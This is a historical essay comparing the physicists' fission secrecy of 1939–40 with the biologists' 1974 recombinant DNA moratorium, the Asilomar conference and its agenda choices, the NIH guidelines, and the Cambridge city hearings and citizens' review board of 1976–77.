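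No cable came for weeks, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. At Columbia University, Szilard and Fermi had found the same thing. Szilard and Teller persuaded a reluctant Fermi to hold back the American papers, and on 31 March their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to ask whether Joliot would do the same. Under the plan, authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but editors would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Physicists in Britain promised support, and a group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers. Bohr went along with the plan, though he doubted it would work.

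Joliot and his colleagues replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They had already seen an American news service report neutron results from Washington. Szilard answered that those results concerned a harmless side effect, but Joliot cabled back that he favoured publishing. In a letter later that month, now in the UC San Diego Library, he agreed with a pact in principle but said it could work only if it included every laboratory able to study the question.

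On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, which began to support uranium research.

The physicists tried again in 1940 to keep their results secret, and succeeded. Szilard withheld his own paper on how a nuclear reactor might work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, asked him to. German scientists measured carbon's absorption wrongly and abandoned it for deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. If they had read Fermi's result, they might have built a reactor.

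In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who later edited *Science*. They had made a new element, neptunium, without seeing that it was a step towards plutonium, which could fuel a bomb. Several physicists protested the publication. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, a member of a National Research Council committee, wrote to journal editors asking them to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His committee circulated the sensitive papers to a limited group and promised to publish them one day with their original dates. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

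### Why one restraint broke and the other held

The physicists' pact was more fragile than the biologists' moratorium because a single publication could defeat its purpose. Once Joliot had published the number of neutrons, nobody could make it secret again, and Szilard's friends would have given up credit for nothing by continuing to hold back. If one biologist had broken the moratorium, the others would still have reduced the danger by keeping to it. The number of laboratories does not explain the difference, since only the groups in Paris and New York were doing the crucial experiment in early 1939, while many biologists could join pieces of DNA by 1974.

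Rivalry also affected the two cases differently. Joliot's group believed that laboratories everywhere were racing them, and they needed to publish first to attract money for nuclear power. Szilard offered to protect their priority, but his cable was sent on behalf of two refugees without senior positions at Columbia. Weart thinks the French might have taken the offer more seriously from Fermi or Bohr. The 1974 letter came from the leaders of the field, who were putting off their own experiments along with everyone else's. Some competition continued, and Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium.

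The physicists also had to arrange their pact in private, since announcing it would have drawn attention to what they hoped to hide. This secrecy allowed misunderstandings, such as the French belief that the secret was already out. But Berg's committee could print its request in three leading journals, where every biologist could see what it covered. Anyone who ignored the request would have struggled to publish their results without revealing that they had done so.

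Money and institutions probably also mattered. In 1939 no agency or academy backed Szilard. Berg's committee wrote for the National Research Council, the same body that Breit had used, and addressed one of its requests to the NIH. A biologist who depended on NIH grants had reason to cooperate even if the letter did not persuade her. Breit's scheme shared these advantages, and the fall of France also helped it by making American physicists feel that they were almost at war. Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier.

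The comparison is limited because the physicists stopped publishing but continued their research, which they kept secret partly to get a bomb before Germany did. The National Library of Medicine calls the biologists' 1974 moratorium the first in the history of science, which is fair if a moratorium means stopping experiments.

### Whether stopping needs less authority

When Baltimore put aside his polio experiments, he exposed his neighbours to no new germ. If he was being too cautious, he could start again in a few months, whereas nobody could have put out the atmosphere if the Trinity test had ignited it. He was also deciding about his own work, so he needed no authority over anyone else.

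Waiting can also be worthwhile when people expect to learn something. Suppose going ahead now carries a probability p of a disaster that would do harm D, and a year's study would reveal the danger in time to avoid it. If a year's delay loses benefits worth b, waiting is better on average when pD is greater than b. If D is the death of everyone, even a tiny p may be enough to justify waiting.

But b also falls on people whom nobody asked. In 1974 biologists hoped that recombinant DNA would give them human insulin and treatments for inherited disease. A delay is reversible for a laboratory, which can run the experiment later, but not for a patient who dies in the meantime. Nobody could name those patients in advance, but nobody could name the victims of an escaped bacterium either, so a decision that counts one group should also count the other.

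Some would answer that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. On that view, a biologist who releases a germ wrongs her victims in a way that a biologist who delays a cure does not. This is a reason to prefer stopping when the expected harms of stopping and going ahead are close. But the harm from delay still counts, especially if only the same few people can develop the cure.

The case of 1942 is harder still. According to Buck, Compton said that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. He may well have been right, but stopping the project for that reason would have meant accepting slavery for other people. He and his colleagues also feared that Germany was building a bomb. If they had stopped, German physicists might have taken the same risk with the atmosphere in their own test, and the world would have faced both dangers.

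Stopping your own work is also different from asking others to stop theirs. The eleven signers had already made their names, and two had invented the method everyone wanted to use. A graduate student who put off her thesis gave up more, and she would have found it hard to refuse people who might judge her next grant application. Szilard had seen this problem in 1940 and proposed extra pay for young physicists who withheld their papers, to compensate them for the sacrifice, but Berg's letter offered no compensation.

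So stopping needs less authority than going ahead, provided that other people can overrule the decision. The biologists announced their pause openly, named the experiments it covered and called for a meeting within months. If the NIH or a foreign government had thought the delay too harmful, it could have objected and paid someone to do the experiments. Berg (1995) wrote that one goal of the moratorium was to provide time for that meeting. The letter gave no date for resuming the experiments, so without the meeting the pause would have had no obvious end, and a few scientists would in effect have decided which treatments other people could hope for.

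The physicists gave outsiders no such chance to object. Before Trinity, people outside the project had never heard of the risk, and if Bethe had been wrong, no one would have survived to object afterwards. Breit's committee had also stopped papers from being published, but it did so in secret and to benefit research that continued. Readers who never saw the papers could not ask whether that research should continue.

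## The Asilomar conference and who sets the question

Berg's letter had called for an international meeting, and he chaired the committee that decided who would attend, what they would discuss and how they would reach a conclusion. Its other active members were Baltimore, Singer, Richard Roblin of Harvard and Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England. The Asilomar conference produced an agreement among about 150 experts, which is how people often remember it, but these five organizers settled a good deal before the others arrived and wrote the final text after everyone had gone home.

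### The guest list

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues write in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* that they invited people picked by the session chairmen, people doing or planning recombinant DNA research, and experts who could help assess its dangers. They did not ask governments or scientific societies to send representatives. Others suggested names, but the final list was Berg's, according to Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Fredrickson directed the NIH from 1975 to 1981, so he writes partly as a historian and partly as someone with his own decisions to defend. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* records that European governments, through their joint body, the European Molecular Biology Conference, allocated about $6,000 to cover the expenses of a scientists' group, the European Molecular Biology Organization, in attending.

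The organizers counted 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) gives a total of 153, including 16 journalists and four lawyers. Fredrickson's list also has 16 journalists. Researchers from General Electric, Merck and two other companies attended.

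The journalists had agreed to stay for the whole conference and to file no stories until it ended. They could tape the sessions for reference but not broadcast the tapes. These terms probably made it easier for scientists to change their minds in front of their rivals. They also meant that newspaper readers learned of the arguments only after the participants had voted.

Because Berg chose people for their involvement in the research, the participants understood the experiments, and other biologists were likely to listen to them. Many participants also had work that depended on the outcome. Even on laboratory safety, the list favoured experts in joining DNA over experts in how infections spread. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause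 epidemics, and they admitted that they had too little experience of it. He later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad".

### Three days of argument and a morning of voting

Three working groups brought proposals. Richard Novick's group, on plasmids and the viruses that infect bacteria, sorted experiments into six classes, from those with hazards known to be insignificant to those that nobody should do for the present under any circumstances. Aaron Shatkin's group, on animal viruses, misunderstood the timetable and wrote its report the night before the conference. It proposed that most such work go ahead under the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for tumour viruses of moderate risk. One member, Andrew Lewis, dissented and wanted to wait for safer ways of carrying the DNA. Donald Brown's group considered DNA from animals and other higher organisms, and was most suspicious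 of random fragments from mammals.

Berg admitted on the first day that the organizers had no experience making a decision like this one. Baltimore exaggerated when he warned the participants that if they could not agree, they had nobody else to turn to. The NIH already had an advisory committee, which was due to meet the day after the conference, and a British working party had reported to Parliament in January.

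Lawyers spoke on the third evening, in a panel chosen by Daniel Singer, Maxine Singer's husband. Alexander Capron of the University of Pennsylvania told the scientists that the public would insist on having a say, through government and the law. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University described how courts might hold them liable if an organism escaped and hurt someone. He added that the Secretary of Labor might have the final word on their laboratories, because workplace safety law covered them. Fredrickson thinks this session made the scientists more determined to unite and finish the job themselves. Peterson thinks it increased support for compulsory safety practices. Both could be true, since adopting strict rules themselves was a way for the scientists to avoid having rules imposed on them.

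The organizers spent that night drafting a provisional statement in six sections. On Thursday morning Berg had until noon to get it approved. He hoped to avoid a series of ballots, but Brenner forced a vote by asking for reactions to a single sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Nearly everyone agreed. The participants then argued about the details until the lunch bell, when Berg called for a show of hands on the whole statement. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording.

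One observer counted about four hands against the statement. Five people have claimed or received credit for opposing it: Cohen, Watson, the Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg, Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky. Anderson voted in favour, and explained years later that he had not had time to consider all the issues and so could not be completely negative.

The vote is good evidence that these scientists wanted to resume work under safeguards. It is weaker evidence that they supported the particular rules, because they never discussed the fifth section, which apparently concerned how to monitor compliance. Nobody outside the committee voted on the final wording, because the organizers redrafted the statement after the conference, taking account of the ballots and later letters, before publishing it in June 1975.

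### Matching experiments to containment

The conference's final text, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), rests on the principle that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk. Biological containment uses weakened bacteria and vectors (the plasmids or viruses that carry new DNA into a host) that cannot spread to other hosts. Brenner had promoted this approach during the conference, and some participants stayed up late designing a safer virus.

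| Level | Experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The hazard is measurable and very small, as with DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | The organism is new but unlikely to be more harmful or harder to treat | As above, with no pipetting by mouth, restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that creates a mist |
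| Moderate | The organism might well cause disease or ecological damage | As above, with gloves, air pressure that draws air inwards, and weakened hosts and vectors |
| High | The damage could be severe | As above, with airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, and rigorously tested hosts and vectors |

Suppose a biologist wants to cut up all the DNA of a frog, join the pieces to plasmids and grow them in *E. coli*. She doesn't know what most of the pieces do. Under the Asilomar scheme she can work at the low level of containment because a frog is cold-blooded, if she uses the safest available host and vector and the frog does not make a dangerous product such as a toxin.

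If she uses monkey DNA instead, she has to move to a moderate-level laboratory and use a host and vector that she can show grow poorly outside it. The technique is the same, but the organizers thought the DNA of warm-blooded animals, especially primates, was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people.

If she later purified one monkey gene, learned what it does and judged it harmless, she could return to the low level and use an ordinary vector. If the gene made a toxin, however, she would have to put off the experiment. The organizers also deferred experiments with DNA from highly dangerous germs, and experiments that involved growing more than ten litres of bacteria that might make a harmful product.

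Much of this was guesswork. Berg and colleagues wrote that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and nobody had found a dangerous virus in the fragments of monkey DNA that the rule treated as risky. But in an article that Peterson quotes, Berg recalled that the idea of grading experiments by risk had turned the debate around. People who disagreed about whether the research was safe could still accept that some experiments were safer than others. The scheme also rewarded caution, because researchers who built a weaker bacterium might be able to use a cheaper laboratory.

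### What the organizers left out

According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Baltimore told the opening session that the genetic engineering of human beings and the military use of gene splicing were outside the meeting's scope. Human genetic engineering raised ethical and political questions that might obscure the technical discussion of hazards. Baltimore said that gene splicing was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, but that the meeting "is not designed to deal with that question".

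The guest list helped keep the agenda narrow. The organizers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who had taught a course on the social consequences of manipulating genes. When Brown asked him about the risks of hybrid organisms, Signer proposed discussing eugenics and who should control the direction of research, and the organizers did not invite him.

The question of weapons came up anyway. Novick's group wanted the conference to call for an international treaty banning the genetic alteration of microorganisms for any military purpose. Cobb (2025) reports in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that the organizers left this proposal out of their overnight draft. When participants objected, Baltimore answered that opinion had split, and that some people saw the matter as "a philosophical question of rights of free inquiry". Berg then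 proposed a sentence saying that some experiments "should not be done at all" whatever containment was available at the time, and most people accepted it.

This compromise changed the reason for abstaining. Novick's group had objected to the purpose of military work, so their objection would apply even in a perfectly sealed laboratory. Berg's wording referred to current containment, and the published statement deferred certain experiments because existing laboratories could not contain them. A military laboratory with better containment could have met that objection.

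There was a good case for a narrow agenda. The participants had three and a half days, and many had never met specialists in one another's fields. In 2000 a non-scientist who had attended the conference brought many of its leaders back to Asilomar. In his account, excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing*, they agreed that the meeting had succeeded only because the organizers had limited it to safety. Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy, listed the limits on discussion among the conference's faults, but Fredrickson notes that Krimsky also conceded that a more open process might have lost control of the issues.

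Baltimore told the participants that the hazards mattered more for this meeting than the benefits, and the organizers asked speakers to play the benefits down. The organizers therefore did not simply exclude whatever was awkward for biologists. If they had only wanted permission to resume their experiments, they would presumably have emphasized benefits such as making insulin.

### The Soviet delegates and the patent

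Five Soviet scientists attended the conference. At the end, one of them, A. A. Bayev, told the other participants that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. By then the Soviet Union had begun a secret programme, code-named FERMENT, to develop biological weapons with recombinant DNA. Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that members of the Soviet delegation were involved in the programme, but does not name them.

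A debate at Asilomar probably wouldn't have made much difference to FERMENT. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the conference, and an American arms control official told Baltimore that it already covered any new biological weapons. The Soviet government ignored the treaty and would hardly have paid more attention to a resolution by biologists. But a discussion might have made the participants less ready to treat accidents as the main danger. Cobb points out that Matthew Meselson of Harvard, an expert on bacterial genetics and biological warfare, wasn't there to start one.

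Commerce was the other large omission, although at least one organizer, Berg, knew about a patent application that most participants did not know about. Stanford had filed it in November 1974, naming Cohen and Boyer as the inventors. John Morrow, a former student in Berg's laboratory who had worked with Cohen and Boyer on the toad experiment, wrote to Berg about the application on 23 January 1975. He also asked Cohen and Boyer why he was not a co-inventor, and how anyone could patent work that the NIH had mainly paid for.

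Cobb writes that Berg was horrified to discover the patent a few weeks before the conference. According to Yi, Stanford's licensing manager, Niels Reimers, had approached both Berg and Cohen in 1974 about making money from the technique, and Berg had expressed reservations. Berg may have known that Stanford was interested without knowing that it had filed. Early in February, Reimers and Stanford biochemists met in Berg's office to discuss whether to drop the application. They also worried about how other scientists would see a university seeking a patent while telling everyone else to go slow.

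Berg feared that publicity about the patent would derail the discussion of safety. Cobb thinks that if people had known about it, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich quickly. Yi finds no widespread awareness of the patent at the meeting, though a few people knew. Robert Helling, who had also worked with Cohen and Boyer, asked Cohen about it there, but Cohen refused to discuss it.

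Cohen, one of the two named inventors, also helped propose safety rules for the technique as a member of Novick's working group. He told Stanford's lawyer that he would not profit personally, and later argued that the university could use the patent to make companies follow safety rules. He also voted against the final statement, so it would be too simple to see the conference as a scheme to protect his invention. But the participants could not take his interest into account if they had not heard of it.

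### How a question decides part of the answer

Suppose a town council plans a road through a park and asks its engineers whether the speed limit should be 30 or 50 kilometres an hour. The engineers disagree and hold a fair vote, but the council will build the road whichever side wins. An engineer who would rather keep the park as it is has no way to vote against the road, so the council can truthfully report that none of its experts did.

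Setting a question is a form of authority because whoever sets it decides part of the answer. At Asilomar the organizers asked, in effect, how scientists could do these experiments without harming laboratory workers or the public. The participants could propose gloves, airlocks or a further delay, but the question left no room to answer that nobody should own the method, or that society should first decide whether to alter human genes. The Interim Committee had similarly limited the question in 1945 when it asked its Scientific Panel to comment on the "initial use" of the bomb.

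Authority over the agenda is easy to miss because organizers exercise it before the vote, and the vote records only how people chose among the remaining answers. It is also unavoidable, because somebody has to write the agenda, and a meeting that takes up every question at once will probably settle none of them. The organizers' choices are easier to defend when another body could take up the questions they left out in time.

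By that standard, some of their omissions were more serious than others. Governments had already signed a treaty on biological weapons. Nobody in 1975 could alter the genes of a human embryo, so there was time to debate that elsewhere. But *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* finds that public debate in the years after the conference moved away from human genetic engineering and towards escaping germs and the regulation of laboratories. The conference was not the only cause, since local disputes also concerned laboratories, but people can stop discussing a subject once they have put it aside for later.

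The silence about the patent is the hardest to defend. Stanford was already pursuing it, and the US patent office accepted most of the claims on the process in an initial decision on 31 March 1975, about a month after the conference. Berg or Cohen could have disclosed the application in a sentence without opening a debate on the ethics of commerce, and the participants could then have decided whether it mattered.

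### From statement to federal guidelines

The NIH advisory committee first met on 28 February, the day after the conference ended, and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The committee can hardly have reconsidered the organizers' question in a day, and its task was to turn their answer into detailed rules.

The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains that the NIH had the resources and scientific authority to regulate the research because it was the main funder. Its funding role also gave it a conflict of interest, since it wanted the work it regulated to succeed. Scientists preferred the NIH to agencies with legal powers. Fredrickson accepted their wish for "guidelines, not regulations", but he insisted on consulting the public.

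The process of writing the guidelines was less smooth than the Congressional Research Service (1982) makes it sound when it describes them as a formal version of the Asilomar report. In the summer of 1975 the advisory committee approved a draft that many biologists thought weaker than the Asilomar statement. Berg objected, and 48 scientists at a workshop signed a letter of protest. The committee tightened the draft in December. The protests count against the suspicion that biologists wanted the loosest rules they could get, although some surely did. Fredrickson then took comments from a second committee that included ethicists, students and a judge, and issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976.

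The National Institutes of Health (1976) announced that the guidelines would govern its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors, and that it expected others to adopt them. But it had no legal power to regulate anyone. A university that broke the rules might lose its grants, while a company using its own money faced no such penalty. Members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research more widely, but none passed, partly because scientists lobbied against them. Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for the NIH, later gave some companies a reason to comply by instructing the Food and Drug Administration to approve only products whose makers had followed the guidelines.

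Even laboratories under the guidelines did not always follow them. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at UC San Francisco, began cloning the rat gene for insulin with a plasmid he believed the NIH had approved, but the NIH had not yet certified it for use. His group discovered the mistake on 4 February, kept working with the clones for some weeks, and eventually destroyed them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the same university reported that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

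Boyer found a legal way around the restrictions. Genentech, the company he had co-founded in April 1976, wanted to make human insulin in bacteria. Cloning the natural human gene would have required a laboratory at the highest level of containment, so Genentech had chemists build an artificial gene instead. The guidelines were meant to guard against unknown fragments that might come with natural DNA, so they did not restrict the artificial gene. In September 1978, Genentech's scientists and their collaborators put it into bacteria. This approach arguably avoided the hazard as well as the restrictions, since a gene built to order could not contain a hidden virus.

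By then the feared hazards looked much less likely. Scientists at a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. Biologists also discovered that sequences called introns interrupt many animal genes. Bacteria lack the machinery to remove introns, so they would seldom make working proteins from natural animal DNA. Peterson reports that experiments continued after 1976 without any material escaping. The NIH began to relax the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978 and moved many experiments to lower levels of containment.

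The Asilomar organizers had planned for this, writing that protection should be greatest at the start and change as people learned more. Fredrickson argues that nobody should judge the conference by the later absence of accidents, because the participants could not have foreseen it. The relaxation is better evidence that the rules responded to what scientists found, which many rules do not. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, writes that the protocols are still in force in the United States, and Fredrickson found parts of the original agreement in the 1991 guidelines.

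But experiments on bacteria could only answer the question the organizers had asked. They could show that a laboratory needed fewer airlocks, but not who should own the technique or whether doctors should use it on people. The NIH advisory committee had started out by adopting rules for containing microbes. At its forty-second meeting, in February 1990, one of the main agenda items was whether to extend an experiment that put a recombinant gene into cancer patients.

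## The exclusion of the public and two attempts to include it

Nobody went to Asilomar in 1975 to speak for the people who lived near the laboratories. Critics have objected to this for fifty years, for different reasons. Some object to the lack of consent, because an escaped organism might have infected people who had no say in the rules. Others object that the participants understood little outside molecular biology. Still others suspect that the biologists regulated themselves to stop anyone else from doing it.

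These complaints need different remedies. If Berg had invited a sewage engineer and five specialists in epidemics, the participants would have known more, but the neighbours would still have had no say. Votes for fifty residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, would have given them one, but the rules might have been worse.

### Consent, knowledge and motive

Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts complained in 1975 that scientists had been making public policy in private. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that grew out of the protests against the Vietnam War, told the participants in an open letter that such decisions "cannot be made without public participation", as *Asilomar Goes Underground* records.

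In November 1974, the historian Charles Weiner heard Baltimore lecture at MIT about the coming conference. Weiner admired the biologists' effort to act responsibly, but wondered how they could "exclude the public in a matter that should be of public concern" (Leber 2025, *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*).

The organizers let journalists attend, and *Rolling Stone* ran a report several pages long that June. This is a good answer to a charge of secrecy, but the reporters could not vote, and because of the embargo their readers had no chance to affect the result.

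The safety record is a better defence, but only against the complaint about knowledge. According to Cambridge Day (2026), nobody knows of a public health crisis anywhere that came from recombinant DNA, and dangerously bad rules would probably have done visible harm in fifty years. The record doesn't answer the complaint about consent because, like the chemist who treats her neighbours' well at night, the biologists could have been right about the danger and still have lacked permission.

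Shobita Parthasarathy, who directs a science policy programme at the University of Michigan, objects to how Asilomar treated knowledge, and the safety record does not resolve that objection either. In a *Science* editorial, summarized in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), she argues that the conference encouraged people to think that only scientists with the relevant expertise should guide the rules, and that physical danger should be the main concern. Countries in the global South later had other concerns. Campaigners there consulted farmers, some governments contested the ownership of modified crops, and some banned or suspended particular uses. In her view, Western scientists dismissed these responses and missed a chance to learn from them. Cobb notes that no one from the global South or China attended in 1975.

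The conference's leaders later credited its success to their narrow agenda. This is a fair reply to Parthasarathy about the conference itself, because nobody had yet made a genetically modified crop and a debate about farmers and patents would have had little evidence to draw on. It is a weaker defense of those who have since presented the conference as a model for other technologies.

The organizers also left out people who knew a lot about laboratory safety. In the spring of 1976 the MIT chapter of Science for the People surveyed 150 technicians, graduate students and others, and drew attention to a lack of clean places to eat, poor training, and the lack of any system for enforcing safe practice. Even the lowest level of containment in the Asilomar rules had forbidden eating in the laboratory, and a technician might have pointed out to the organizers that staff needed somewhere else to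 eat.

The biologists' own words support the complaint about motive more than any other. In his 1974 lecture Baltimore admitted that they were "stuck between self-interest of scientists and the public interest". Cobb thinks the participants accepted reform because they feared federal regulation would be harsher. Weiner interviewed many of those involved and concluded that the biologists worried a great deal about public opinion and tried to anticipate and control it.

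Defenders of the conference cite the same fear of harsher law in its favour, since a clumsy statute might have stopped useful research for years. In doing so, they concede that the biologists wanted to keep outsiders away, and dispute only whether this was wrong. That depends on what the outsiders would have done if they had been included.

In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that the scientists at Asilomar should have worried about the effects of excluding outsiders. Self-regulation may win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while, he writes, but it has eventually produced "reactive distrust". His claim fits what followed the conference, which Fredrickson describes as half a decade of recriminations and anxiety.

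The cause is harder to establish. Robert Neer, a Cambridge resident who later helped write rules for private companies, told Cambridge Day that people took the scientists' pause as an admission of guilt. If he was right, the biologists might have caused less alarm by keeping their worries private. Americans had also just lived through Vietnam, Watergate and the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. Many would have distrusted experts in 1976 whatever had happened at Asilomar.

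### The hearings in Cambridge

The NIH guidelines of 1976 ranked laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4. Harvard wanted to convert some rooms into a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA. City rules required a public meeting about the building work, so in February Harvard announced one in the classified advertisements of a local newspaper. The notice mentioned plans to "renovate" space for research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids" but did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came.

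Some Harvard biologists, including Ruth Hubbard and her husband, the Nobel laureate George Wald, objected to the laboratory. Opponents invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to a university meeting on the plan. In June the *Boston Phoenix*, a weekly newspaper, put the story on its cover, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci called hearings.

Vellucci had quarrelled with Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve a parking problem. He represented working-class East Cambridge and gained politically from the fight. He also had reasons to take the danger seriously. He suspected that his father had died of a disease caught at work in the city, and some of his relatives washed glassware in university laboratories.

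The council heard testimony on 23 June and 7 July 1976. Both hearings ran past midnight, in front of television cameras and a banner that read "No recombination without representation". Science History Institute's *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025) reproduces much of the argument. Vellucci told the witnesses to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations, and demanded to know whether they could guarantee that there was no risk, which no scientist could honestly have done.

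Other councillors asked better questions. When Mark Ptashne, the Harvard biologist who wanted the laboratory, said that no recombinant DNA experiment had ever produced a known dangerous organism, Councillor David Clem asked him what the hell he was going to do if one did. Ptashne replied that the probability was extraordinarily low, and Clem told him that he had not answered the question. Clem was right, because Ptashne had described how likely an accident was without saying what he would do after one.

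Clem later said he soon realized he could not judge the scientific risk, so he looked at how the guidelines had been written. He asked Maxine Singer, who represented the NIH, whether she believed in civilian control of the military. He meant that people with a stake in an activity should not both promote and regulate it. Jonathan King, a molecular biologist at MIT who opposed the laboratory, compared the guidelines to tobacco safety rules written by the tobacco industry. Singer, who had helped raise the alarm in 1973, said she was surprised to be thought unconcerned.

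King also told the council that which pipette to use was a scientific issue, but whether to go ahead with the research was one of social policy. He said the people of Cambridge should decide, because they paid the taxes and bore the risk. The two issues can't be fully separated, since nobody can sensibly decide whether to accept a risk without some idea of its size, which depends partly on technical details such as the choice of pipette. But Clem's questions show that a layman can find a gap in an answer, or a conflict of interest, without knowing any biology.

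Vellucci proposed banning all recombinant DNA work in the city for two years. Ptashne protested that this would stop virtually every experiment in his department, including many that nobody had called dangerous. Accounts differ on what the council did instead. *Asilomar Goes Underground* describes a three-month moratorium on all recombinant DNA work, while Cambridge Day gives its length as six months. Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, published that year, reports a 5–4 vote for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments only. The narrower version is easier to believe because Science for the People had no reason to understate the council's action.

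The council had this power because Massachusetts law let cities remove or prevent dangers to public health. Nobody at Asilomar had treated the research as a matter for a city health department. Once Vellucci and his colleagues did, the biologists faced a body that, unlike the NIH, could forbid an experiment regardless of who funded it.

### The citizens' review board

The council also voted to create a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. That August, the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had chosen its members (City of Cambridge, 1976). He had rejected a panel of scientists because scientists disagreed about the danger and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones without a settled view. He had also rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two sides to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. So he asked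 residents "from different walks of life" to serve.

The City of Cambridge listed nine board members, though later accounts count seven or eight. The nine were the commissioner of health, a doctor certified in infectious diseases, a public health nurse, a nun who served as secretary to a hospital's board, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a former councillor, a member of a neighbourhood committee, and Sheldon Krimsky, who taught urban and environmental policy at Tufts University and later wrote a history of the controversy. The commissioner was to chair the board and also receive its advice. By January the former mayor, Daniel Hayes, was chairing the board, so perhaps the commissioner had stepped back.

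Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. Its members could hire consultants, ask Harvard and MIT for reports and laboratory plans, and take questions from residents. They met twice a week for more than four months and spent over 100 hours hearing testimony and deliberating. They worked as a kind of citizens' court, asking whether the research was safe "beyond all reasonable doubt", and one member said they had reached agreement as juries do, by wearing one another out.

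The board's report of January 1977 let P3 work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with further conditions. The most important required every P3 experiment to use a weakened strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Hayes, quoted in Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, explained that this would add one more caution "at not much trouble to the researcher". The board had borrowed the idea from a study at the University of Michigan. The board also wanted laboratories to monitor their workers' health and check whether any organisms escaped.

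In February the council voted down Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban, then unanimously adopted the board's recommendations. Dalton reports that Vellucci voted for them but filed an affidavit recording his opposition. The ordinance prohibited P4 experiments and created a five-member committee to oversee the universities' safety committees. According to the National Library of Medicine, those safety committees had to include laboratory technicians, and workers had to have safety training. Science for the People had raised the lack of training in a survey the year before, and the rules from Asilomar had not given technicians a place on safety committees.

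The ordinance hindered some research. Baltimore told MIT's provost that the city prohibited work he wanted to do that the NIH allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, fearing delay, took a gene-cloning experiment to Porton Down, a British laboratory for research on biological warfare. But the board had not caused the catastrophe that biologists expected from outside control. Harvard finished its P3 laboratory only after the council had voted. By then, the NIH had relaxed its rules, and Ptashne could do his experiments in an ordinary laboratory.

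### What the board shows about lay competence

Wald and Matthew Meselson disagreed about the research, but both praised the board's work. Wald said the board had educated itself well and shown "sober judgement". Meselson's one reservation was that the rule about weakened bacteria was stricter than necessary. Respect from both sides, especially from Wald, who had lost, is at least some evidence that the verdict was fair.

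Rae Goodell, who worked with Weiner, was less impressed. According to Leber, she argued in 1979 that the board lacked the biological and technical expertise to assess the risk, and that citizen committees were nothing new in Cambridge. She is right that nobody on the board had done research in biology. But one member was an expert in infectious disease, and Ephraim Anderson had complained at Asilomar that the biologists on one panel knew too little about that subject. The board may have been better equipped than some of the experts to judge whether a germ might spread through a city.

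Most of the members learned the subject as jurors do, by listening to specialists argue. This depended on having specialists who disagreed. Harvard and MIT sent eminent scientists to the hearings, and Watson and Berg wrote to Vellucci, but the city also had Wald, Hubbard and King, who could explain what was wrong with the official case. Colleagues walked past King for years without saying hello because he had done so. Equally sensible residents in a town with one university and no dissenting scientists might have heard only one side.

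The board's independence mattered at least as much as its knowledge. Its members wrote that, because of who they were, they had never worried about the universities losing grants or researchers, a concern they called the "empathy factor". Even an honest panel of biologists would have found that concern hard to ignore.

The council gave ordinary residents more influence over this research than anyone else had, and they produced rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's. That suggests the biologists at Asilomar overestimated the risk that involving outsiders would lead to harsher laws. Their fear was still reasonable, since the mayor wanted a two-year ban and the council approved even its temporary halt by only one vote. The five months of study probably influenced the result more than the two nights of shouting did.

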